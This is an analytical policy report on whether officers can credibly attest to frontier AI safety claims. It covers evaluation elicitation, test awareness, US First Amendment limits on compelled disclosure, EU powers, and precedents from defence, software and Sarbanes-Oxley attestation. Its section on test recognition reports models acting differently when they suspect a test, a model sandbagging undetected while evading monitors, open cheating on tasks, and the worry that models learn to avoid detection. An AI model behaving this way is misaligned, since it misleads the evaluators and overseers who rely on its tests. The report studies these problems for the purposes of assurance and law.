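The upper bound of 5.8% applies only to the elicitation the testers used, and better elicitation can change a result enormously. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two *harnesses*, the software that connects the model to the games. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

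| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The model did far better in the second harness with its reasoning switched off than in the first at full effort, and the better results also cost less. An officer who asked only how much her team had spent on testing would have learned little about how well her team had tested the model.

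OpenAI had noticed the same effect on an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

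OpenAI looked for the problem because the low score was disappointing. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge is welcome because it lets the developer release the model with fewer restrictions, so its staff have much less reason to check whether a setting is wrong. Under-elicitation is therefore especially dangerous in the results that an officer would have to sign for.

ARC Prize treats both figures as valid answers to different questions. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it. ARC Prize now plans to publish both, clearly labelled, but news coverage can omit such labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses.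 For a safety claim, the higher figure is the relevant one, because someone who wants to misuse a model will use whatever works best.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model can affect the result of its own evaluation, because it may behave differently when it detects a test. The stock counted in a financial audit can't do this, although managers sometimes move it between warehouses to fool the auditor.

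*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. The models had to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model scored highest.

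These scores measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they then act differently. The scores also depend on elicitation. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could understate a model's score by as much as 0.08, and could not rule out that a model might conceal what it had recognised.

Other researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI's card for Astra contains several such measurements:

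- In Apollo Research's tests, Astra voiced such suspicions in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at the former setting.
- When OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its own staff, Astra voiced them in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%.
- In the original records of those coding tasks, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%.

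Apollo's scenarios were probably easier to recognise as tests because its researchers built them to tempt the model into misconduct. All these figures are likely to be minimums, because Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always put it into words.

A large sample can't correct for this. In one of Apollo's simulations, Astra labelled data for research on the welfare of AI models. It produced no false labels in 20,000 runs in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. By the formula above, the upper bound on the rate of false labels is about 0.015%. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Astra often suspected it was being tested and the testing period lasted only three days.

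OpenAI tried to allow for the problem in its replayed coding tasks by excluding every case in which either model voiced suspicion that it was being tested. In the remaining cases, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence that the improvement did not come only from Astra behaving better when it suspected a test, but the method cannot exclude cases in which a model was suspicious and did not write it down.

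For a capability claim, the worry is *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. This result doesn't show that Astra sandbags of its own accord, but it does mean that an officer could not rule out sandbagging just because the monitors had found none.

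Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no improvement in ordinary testing can show that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides a trait during tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. They accept that observing a model's behaviour is enough to show that it has an ability or to measure bias, but they think claims about the absence of hidden objectives need evidence from inside the model.

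METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR says it might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Auditors have a similar worry about a company whose profits rise too smoothly, but they can check its bank statements.

### After the signature

A finance chief attests to figures for a period that has already ended. If a warehouse burns down in January, the company may have to disclose the fire in its December accounts, but the fire doesn't change the value of the stock on the last day of the year. If she learns in January that the stock had already rotted by December, she has to correct the figure. Accountants can usually tell the two situations apart.

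For a model, the distinction is less clear. If someone uses a better prompt in January to get the model to do something dangerous, the model could already do it when the officer signed, so her finding was wrong. If someone connects the model to new laboratory software, the combination may be dangerous even though her finding about the model was right. The ARC-AGI-3 result falls between these two cases. The settings came from outside the model, but arguably they only revealed an ability it already had.

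The way a model is used can change within weeks of an attestation. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents that Astra powers. An officer who signed an attestation at release would have judged a model that people would use in sessions, but within four weeks it was also working continuously.

The tests also change. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons from 170 to 228, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The changes improved the test, but figures from 2025 and 2026 now came from different versions of it. An attestation would need to identify the versions of both the test and the model.

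### Rare harm without a track record

A risk claim adds another difficulty, because it requires an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A bank's estimate that 2% of its borrowers will default may be wrong, but the bank will find out within a few years and adjust. Developers can't check an estimate this way when the event has never happened.

A lack of disasters so far is weak evidence of safety. Ten years without a catastrophe, treated as ten independent trials, would leave an upper bound of 26% on the annual risk. Models are also becoming more capable, so past years are not a fair sample of future ones. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues that risk can keep rising until it materialises, and that the absence of a disaster is only modest evidence against this. He quotes Anthropic's assessment that the model's alignment risk was "very low", but higher than for models before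 Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can tell from this which way Anthropic thinks risk is moving, but not whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million.

In October 2026, the New York City Council questioned four developers about how they measure such risks. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported their answers. Alice Friend of Google said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give certain catastrophic risks precise probabilities. Logan Graham of Anthropic called the work intricate, but said his company had spent four years on it and had published its estimates of how likely certain threats were. When asked about putting numbers on risk, Shane Cahill of Meta said he did not want to be imprecise.

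Only Friend rejected precise probabilities outright. Her answer and Graham's are compatible, since a company can have a rough idea of a likelihood without being able to defend an exact figure. Together they suggest that a law should not require an officer to sign for a single number. The officer would have to invent some of the precision, and readers might mistake it for measurement. A range with stated reasons would be more honest, as it is for shares without a market price. But an honest range might run from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand, and a regulator would struggle to call it false whatever happened.

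The council's speaker, Julie Menin, also asked the witnesses, under oath, to commit to not releasing a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. Somebody could check the test results Menin asked about, but Dwyer's promise depends on OpenAI's own judgment, which makes it much closer to a risk claim.

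### Which claims are closest to a financial figure?

These differences affect some of the four kinds of safety claim more than others. The table compares an example of each kind with the closest thing a finance chief might sign for.

| Claim | Nearest financial counterpart | What an officer can check | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural: "We ran fifty trials on the version we released" | Cash in the bank | Logs, version records and contracts | The developer holds nearly all the records |
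| Result: "None of the fifty trials succeeded" | Revenue | Transcripts, grades and known faults in the test | No standard settles what counts as a success |
| Capability: "The model is below the threshold" | Fair value without a market | Elicitation, the choice of tasks, and how far the finding depends on both | A later sale tests an estimate of value, but a missed ability may come to light only through misuse |
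| Risk: "The remaining danger is acceptable" | Going concern | Assumptions, safeguards and internal disagreement | No past cases exist for comparison, and people disagree about what is acceptable |

It is much easier to support a claim that a model has an ability than a claim that it lacks one. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and a company can support such a claim by showing what the model did. Elicitation and evaluation awareness are mostly problems for claims that an ability is absent, which are the claims that allow a developer to release a model with lighter safeguards.

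An officer could therefore attest to the results of the fifty trials with nearly as much confidence as a finance chief attests to revenue, if the grading rules were set in advance. But running more trials of the same kind would not allow her to attest that the model is below the threshold.

### Is the gap only a matter of maturity?

Some of these differences may disappear as AI evaluation matures. American companies published accounts for decades before federal law imposed common requirements on them in the 1930s. Accountants changed the rules on loan losses more recently, after the 2008 financial crisis, because banks had been recording losses too late. On this view, the standards for AI evaluation are still immature, and its problems are of the same kind that accountants have already dealt with.

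Several of the examples above support this view. ARC Prize published both of its scores with labels, much as a company discloses its accounting method. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Pro partly with AI agents, and it says such flaws are easier to detect than they were recently. OpenAI's replayed coding tasks are also becoming realistic. When a model had to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the replayed one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

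Researchers may even learn to detect deception directly. Seth and Sankarapu cite work on *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In realistic scenarios, the probes flagged between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. If such methods proved reliable, an evaluator would have evidence that the model did not write, much as a financial auditor has bank statements. But outside evaluators rarely have the access that probes require, and Seth and Sankarapu don't think research on models' internals is mature enough to close the gap by itself. Researchers can also test a probe only on deception they already know about.

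The first problem with the comparison to accounting is that tests of AI capability go out of date faster than revenue standards. A revenue standard can last for years because a company's business usually changes slowly. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, advised against using it eighteen months later, and withdrew its support for the replacement within the same year. If a standards body took three years to agree on a test of models' biological skill, it might approve one that every new model could pass.

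More experience would not remove all of the difficulty. If fifty trials all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 6%, however good the profession becomes, although better methods can make the trials more relevant. Catastrophes will also, hopefully, remain too rare for anyone to establish a base rate.

Immaturity therefore seems a good explanation for the weakness of procedural and result claims. Better record-keeping, shared grading rules and outside access could bring these claims close to the standard of ordinary accounts. Immaturity explains only part of the trouble with capability claims and even less of the trouble with risk claims. Finance has not solved the problem of attesting to risk either. Several banks collapsed in 2008 within a year of publishing accounts that raised no doubt about their survival.

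## Can a government compel a developer to attest?

US federal and state governments can probably require a developer to publish facts about its safety tests and require an officer to sign that those facts are accurate. They would have much more trouble requiring the officer to declare that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and it protects both companies and people. No frontier AI statute yet requires such a signature, so the best guidance comes from cases about minerals, social media, climate reports and AI training data. Congress might also override a state's law. The European Union has a firmer power to demand information, but it gets answers to its own questions rather than a public declaration.

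### Facts are easier to compel than opinions

The US Supreme Court set out the lenient rule in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. Under *Zauderer*, a government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

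Courts apply stricter tests to other compelled statements. For commercial speech in general, they use *intermediate scrutiny*, which asks whether a law advances a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. For compelled opinions and other noncommercial speech, they usually apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass strict scrutiny, so the two sides mostly argue over which test applies.

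In 2015, a divided federal appeals court in Washington struck down a disclosure requirement in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. Congress wanted companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The securities regulator required any company that could not rule this out to report that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", and to repeat this on its website. The court's majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels. It also doubted that the phrase was purely factual, because it implied that the company shared moral responsibility for a war. The court left the duty to investigate and report in place.

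A law requiring developers to describe a model as "not found to be safe" would face the same objection, but one requiring them to state how many days the testers had worked would be much harder to challenge.

### What California told companies to report

California has lost one of the most similar cases and part of another. Its law AB 587 required social media companies to tell the state how their terms of service defined and addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and to provide statistics on the posts they had flagged, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, unanimously found that requiring these reports was likely unconstitutional.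 According to the think tank AEI, the judges objected that a company had to describe its practices "in language prescribed by the State" and so reveal its opinion on contentious issues.

The court enjoined much of AB 587 even though the companies already had moderation policies. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, quotes the court as saying that a belief does not become commercial speech just because a company has written it into a policy. A developer could make the same argument about its frontier AI framework.

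The second case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is more useful because the Ninth Circuit sorted several kinds of corporate statement in one ruling, on 9 November 2026. The case concerns two climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) divides these emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers those from the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers all others up and down its supply chain. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the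 court's estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

The majority let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead. It treated those figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, and it compared them to product warnings. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the *Zauderer* test was available. The judges also credited studies finding that such mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

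Scope 3 reporting likely failed because it concerns what suppliers and customers do. All of SB 261 likely failed. According to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026), the court held that the law forces companies to make subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested subject, and that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary reports.

This is a preliminary ruling about who is likely to win, and it may not last. The parties had until 23 November to seek a rehearing, and the Supreme Court could take the case. Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined the *X Corp.* ruling, dissented in part and would have blocked SB 253 as well. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) summarises his view that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

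California has done better with an AI law. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish the sources of their training data, when they collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal judge to suspend the law. The judge refused on 4 March 2026, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). xAI appealed. In its reply, California defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). Courts use that phrase in intermediate scrutiny, so the state seems prepared to defend the law without relying on the lenient test.

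### Applying the cases to safety claims

None of these rulings concerns a developer's signed safety statement, but together they suggest how a court might treat each kind of claim.

| Claim a law might compel | Closest precedent | The developer's best objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural: "We ran fifty trials on the version we released" | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | The state's form implies that fewer trials would be negligent | Valid |
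| Result: "None of the fifty trials succeeded" | Scope 1 and 2 emissions; training data | Someone had to judge what counted as success | Probably valid |
| Capability: "The model is below the threshold" | Between the emissions figures and SB 261 | This is an inference that experts could dispute | Uncertain |
| Risk: "The remaining danger is acceptable" | SB 261 | This is a value judgment about the future | Probably invalid |

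Compelled result claims are easier to defend in court than they may look. Companies also estimate many of their emissions, by multiplying the fuel they burn by a standard factor, and the Ninth Circuit still treated the totals as facts. But those companies share an accepted method of calculation, which AI developers lack. If a law took one side of an unresolved scientific dispute, such as whether a model that cheats has succeeded, a developer could argue that the resulting score was no longer uncontroversial. The state could avoid much of this problem by asking each developer to report its own grading rule along with the score.

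Capability claims are about the developer's own product, which helps the state's legal case. But if the state set a threshold and required every developer to compare its models with it, a developer could object, as X did, to having to describe its work in the government's terms. Letting each developer use its own threshold would weaken that objection but make the signed statements hard to compare.

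Requiring developers to make risk claims has the defects of both SB 261 and Scope 3 reporting, because "acceptable" expresses a value judgment and the amount of danger depends partly on what strangers do with the model. The government's best reply would be that preventing mass deaths is a far stronger interest than informing investors, so the requirement might survive even strict scrutiny. But the government would still have to show that the statement serves that interest and that no less restrictive measure would. One such measure might be disclosure to officials, who could judge the risk themselves if they had the test results, the safeguards and the record of internal dissent. The government would also lack studies linking signed AI risk statements to fewer accidents, whereas California had studies on the effects of emissions reports.

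Even procedural claims would be less secure if other judges adopted Bennett's view. The judge in xAI's case stressed what consumers could learn, but most potential victims of a biological weapon are not the developer's customers. A state would be wise to defend its law both as information for buyers and as protection for the public. The *Sanchez* majority treated a similar pair of interests, informing investors and reducing emissions, as substantial.

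### Does "I believe" help or hurt?

Suppose a statute required an officer to sign the sentence "I believe, after reasonable inquiry, that this model is below CB-2." The state could argue that this wording is mild because she would report only what she thinks, would not have to adopt the government's opinion, and could add her doubts. The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to a similar argument when it upheld the emissions reports, noting that no company had to endorse California's climate policy or attach moral significance to its figures.

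But "I believe" also labels the sentence as an opinion. In the AB 587 case, the judges objected to making X reveal its own view of hate speech, even though the law did not require X to agree with California's. So the words that protect an honest officer from liability under *Omnicare* may help her employer get the requirement struck down. Removing them would be worse, because the officer would then have to state as fact something her tests cannot establish.

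The wording is much easier to defend when it accompanies a statement about records. An officer might sign a statement that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes the report lists every relevant test, identifies the version tested and includes any known fault. Her belief is about whether the report is correct, and a reader can check the report against the files. Americans make a similar declaration about the accuracy of their tax returns.

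A state could also leave the opinion voluntary and regulate the developers that offer one. A law could require any developer that publishes a conclusion, as Anthropic chose to do about CB-2, to have reasonable grounds for it, much as the FTC requires advertisers to have a basis for their claims. Courts give governments far more room to punish misleading commercial statements than to compel new ones. But a cautious developer might publish its scores and omit the conclusion. Readers would then lose the company's own interpretation, though they would also learn something from its failure to address an obvious threshold.

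### Could a state law survive Congress?

Federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, state law. By the start of December 2026, no federal statute had pre-empted state rules on frontier AI safety, though the Trump administration had tried other means. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a state AI law as pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has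 no such power.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but political and legal pressure can still weaken or block state legislation. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee unanimously. It died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

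The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, would be a more serious obstacle. Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. One is the disclosure of test results, thresholds and capabilities related to catastrophic risk, which would cover most of what an attestation contains. The bill's section on outside audits mentions "attestation", but only by someone other than the developer.

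A state could argue that a signature on a report developers already publish is a formality that adds no substantive obligation. This argument is weak if the signature brings a duty to inquire and personal liability. The state could also argue that an older law such as SB 53 is not "new". The text leaves some room for that reading, but the sponsors evidently meant otherwise. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

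Section 9(c) would let states keep their generally applicable laws. California could therefore still use an ordinary consumer protection statute against a developer that lied about its tests, even if it could not require the developer to sign an attestation about them.

Representative Trahan's November rewrite would override only weaker state laws. A state attestation law with a reasonableness test would have a good claim to be more protective than an unsigned federal report. Developers might answer that the threat of liability would make companies disclose less. Without the rewrite's full text, it is unclear who would decide the question.

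Some supporters of strong AI rules want at least some of them to be federal. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the failed bill, opposes broad pre-emption but told a panel on 1 December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Matt Schruers, who speaks for technology companies, wants one national standard. A federal attestation rule could satisfy all three if it were strict enough. The new Congress may struggle to pass one because Democrats will control both chambers but not the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain for this reason.

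Any such rule would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which binds Congress as well as the states.

### Europe can ask direct questions

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act prescribes, and any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The people legally authorised to represent the company must supply this information. They can send it through a lawyer, but the company remains responsible if the information is wrong. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

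A developer's answer to a Commission request under Article 91 is close to an attestation. It comes from people with authority to speak for the company, and carelessness is enough for a penalty. But the Commission has to ask first, which may happen after the model is on sale, and the answer goes to officials, not the public. Article 91 also doesn't require any individual to swear to what they believe.

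European law also separates facts from conclusions to some extent. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents but could not make a company admit that it had broken the law. If courts applied this rule to the AI Act, the Commission could demand every test result on file but might not be able to make a developer state that its safeguards had fallen short of its legal duties.

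American regulators have a narrower power of this kind. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand detailed information about a company's practices without alleging a violation, and require answers under oath. Pao and colleagues note that the FTC used this power in September 2025 to ask makers of companion chatbots what they had told users and parents about their products' negative effects. It could similarly ask a developer about the tests behind its safety claims. The agency chooses which companies to question and when, so these inquiries cannot guarantee a signed statement for every new model.

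### Attestation as a condition of sale

A government can also refuse to buy a model unless the developer attests to its safety, as the US Defense Department does with contractors' cybersecurity. Section 9(c) of the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases of AI, even in the version of the bill that blocks other state duties. A contract could turn the officer's statement into a warranty, so the buyer could claim damages if the statement were false.

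The First Amendment still applies when a government buys AI models, but it restricts a buyer less than a regulator. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that the government could not make groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving money to fight AIDS. Congress could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. A state would be well within this limit if it asked for the test records of a model it was buying, but it would probably exceed the limit if it required the developer to declare publicly that all of its models posed acceptable risk.

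An attestation requirement in government contracts binds only developers that want those contracts. Even then, the attestation might cover only a version specially configured for the government, and not the public one.

Connecticut's new AI law, SB 5, requires large frontier developers to send their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymised reports about catastrophic risk, according to Pao and colleagues. This informs senior people of safety concerns without requiring a public statement. An officer who had received the summaries would find it difficult to say later that she hadn't been told about those concerns.

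## What happened where other fields required attestation before auditors were ready?

Governments have several times required companies to vouch for their own conduct before there were enough auditors to check them. In the United States, the promised outside checks tended to come late, cover fewer companies than planned, or never come at all. The accuracy of the companies' statements is harder to assess. Researchers have compared checked and unchecked companies under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and one study estimated that auditors reduced false reports by more than a third. The other cases are single examples or too recent to judge.

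### Defence contractors score themselves

A contractor that handles sensitive US military information must protect it with security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The contractor scores itself against these controls and sends the result to the Defense Department. A company with every control in place scores 110, and the worst possible score is −203.

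MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. The 246-point gap covers more than three-quarters of the scale, too much to explain by careful assessors disagreeing about a few controls. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's report and three months after the government served it with a subpoena. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted these facts when it settled allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against dishonest claims for government money.

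The facts MORSECORP admitted show that it failed to update its score of 104 after an outside assessment produced a far lower one. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the case the first False Claims Act settlement based on such a failure by a contractor. The admitted facts don't explain how MORSECORP arrived at 104, or whether anyone there knew in January 2021 that the number was wrong. An attestation law without a duty to correct wouldn't cover this kind of failure, because an officer could sign honestly and then stay silent when a later report contradicted her statement.

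Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies the whistleblower as Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, who sued the company and its chief executive. The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money it recovers. Berich's share was $851,000, or about 18.5% of the settlement. His counterpart at an AI developer might be a senior evaluator, who sees test records that no outsider sees.

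In a larger settlement, announced on 3 November 2026, ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government accused them of submitting inaccurate assessments and lacking required security plans for much of the period from 2018 to 2024. The government did not identify any cyberattack or data breach. It could act on a false self-assessment before anyone was harmed because a published list of controls specified what the companies' records should have shown.

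Settlements like these cannot show how common inaccurate scores are, since they concern only the contractors that the government pursued.

### Outside certification stalls

The Defense Department had planned to add outside assessments to these self-assessments. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, contractors would assess themselves in Phase I, and outside assessors would start in Phase II, on 10 November 2026. In July the department suspended Phase II while a task force reviewed the programme. SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) reports that the Phase I self-assessments continue. A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from their requirements but keep the underlying security duties.

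*US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the department acted after complaints about the burden on small contractors. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* gives an example from a congressional hearing in November. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make any repairs needed to pass.

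Part of the cost probably came from a shortage of assessors. In May, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were around 100, while experts thought the Pentagon needed thousands to bring down fees and waiting times. The suspension is unlikely to help, because few firms will train assessors when no contractor has to hire them. A legislature that waits for enough AI auditors before requiring audits could face the same problem.

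Lattie wanted the department to mark more precisely which information needs protection, so that fewer companies would have to pay for an assessment. He did not ask for lower standards. Frontier AI laws already cover only large developers, which could easily afford an audit, so the complaint that stopped Phase II would be much less persuasive coming from them. But the shortage of qualified people would be at least as serious as it was for CMMC.

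### A software form that lasted less than two years

In September 2022, after several prominent cyber incidents, the Biden administration told federal agencies to collect signed statements from their software suppliers. The White House approved a standard form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Suppliers attested that they had developed their software in line with NIST's guidance on secure development, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The attestation covered only the development process, and a company could follow every recommended practice and still sell a program with a serious flaw.

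The White House budget director, Russell Vought, withdrew the general requirement on 23 January 2026. In his memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), he called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The memo gives no figures for what the forms cost or how many were accurate. It lets each agency decide what to ask of its suppliers, and agencies can still use the form.

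Steve Lipner, who directs the software security group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he wrote that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework already and would produce the supporting records as part of its normal work. He worried instead that the form covered only some of the framework's practices. If he is right, signing honestly was difficult mainly for companies with weak security, which were the ones the government most needed to find. But those companies could also sign dishonestly, and they would face no consequences unless somebody checked.

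Supporters of a scheme like this cannot show that the signed statements are accurate unless someone examines a sample of them, and a later government can dismiss the statements as paperwork. This requirement was also easy to withdraw because it rested on White House memos. The Trump administration had already retracted a plan to write it into the federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). An AI attestation that existed only as a purchasing policy would be just as easy to withdraw.

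### Officers signed first, and auditors followed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Since then, chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies have had to certify the accounts, and they face up to $5 million in fines and 20 years in prison for knowingly signing false accounts. Unlike AI officers, these executives already had outside auditors examining their accounts when the requirement began.

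When the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, auditors were not yet giving a separate opinion on *internal controls*, the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. Section 404 of the Act required managers to assess these controls every year and auditors to report on that assessment. The auditors' new oversight board adopted a standard for these audits in 2004, and larger companies have needed them since then.

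Small companies never reached the audit stage. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the audit of internal controls for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Congress exempted these companies permanently in July 2010. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted some companies with low revenue. Managers at all these companies still have to assess their controls, but no auditor has to check what they report.

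### Did the signatures tell investors anything?

On 27 June 2002, shortly before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. Some of the first research on certification studied this order. If a signature told investors something new, share prices should have risen when officers signed and fallen at companies that missed the deadline. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no meaningful reaction in either group. Haslem explained in a Florida State University announcement (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

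*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and reached the opposite conclusion. Companies whose officers certified their accounts had positive abnormal returns on average, meaning their shares did better than the researchers would otherwise have expected. Such studies look at price changes around particular dates, when plenty of other news also moves prices, so a small effect can appear or disappear depending on the dates and comparisons researchers choose. The disagreement suggests that any effect was modest.

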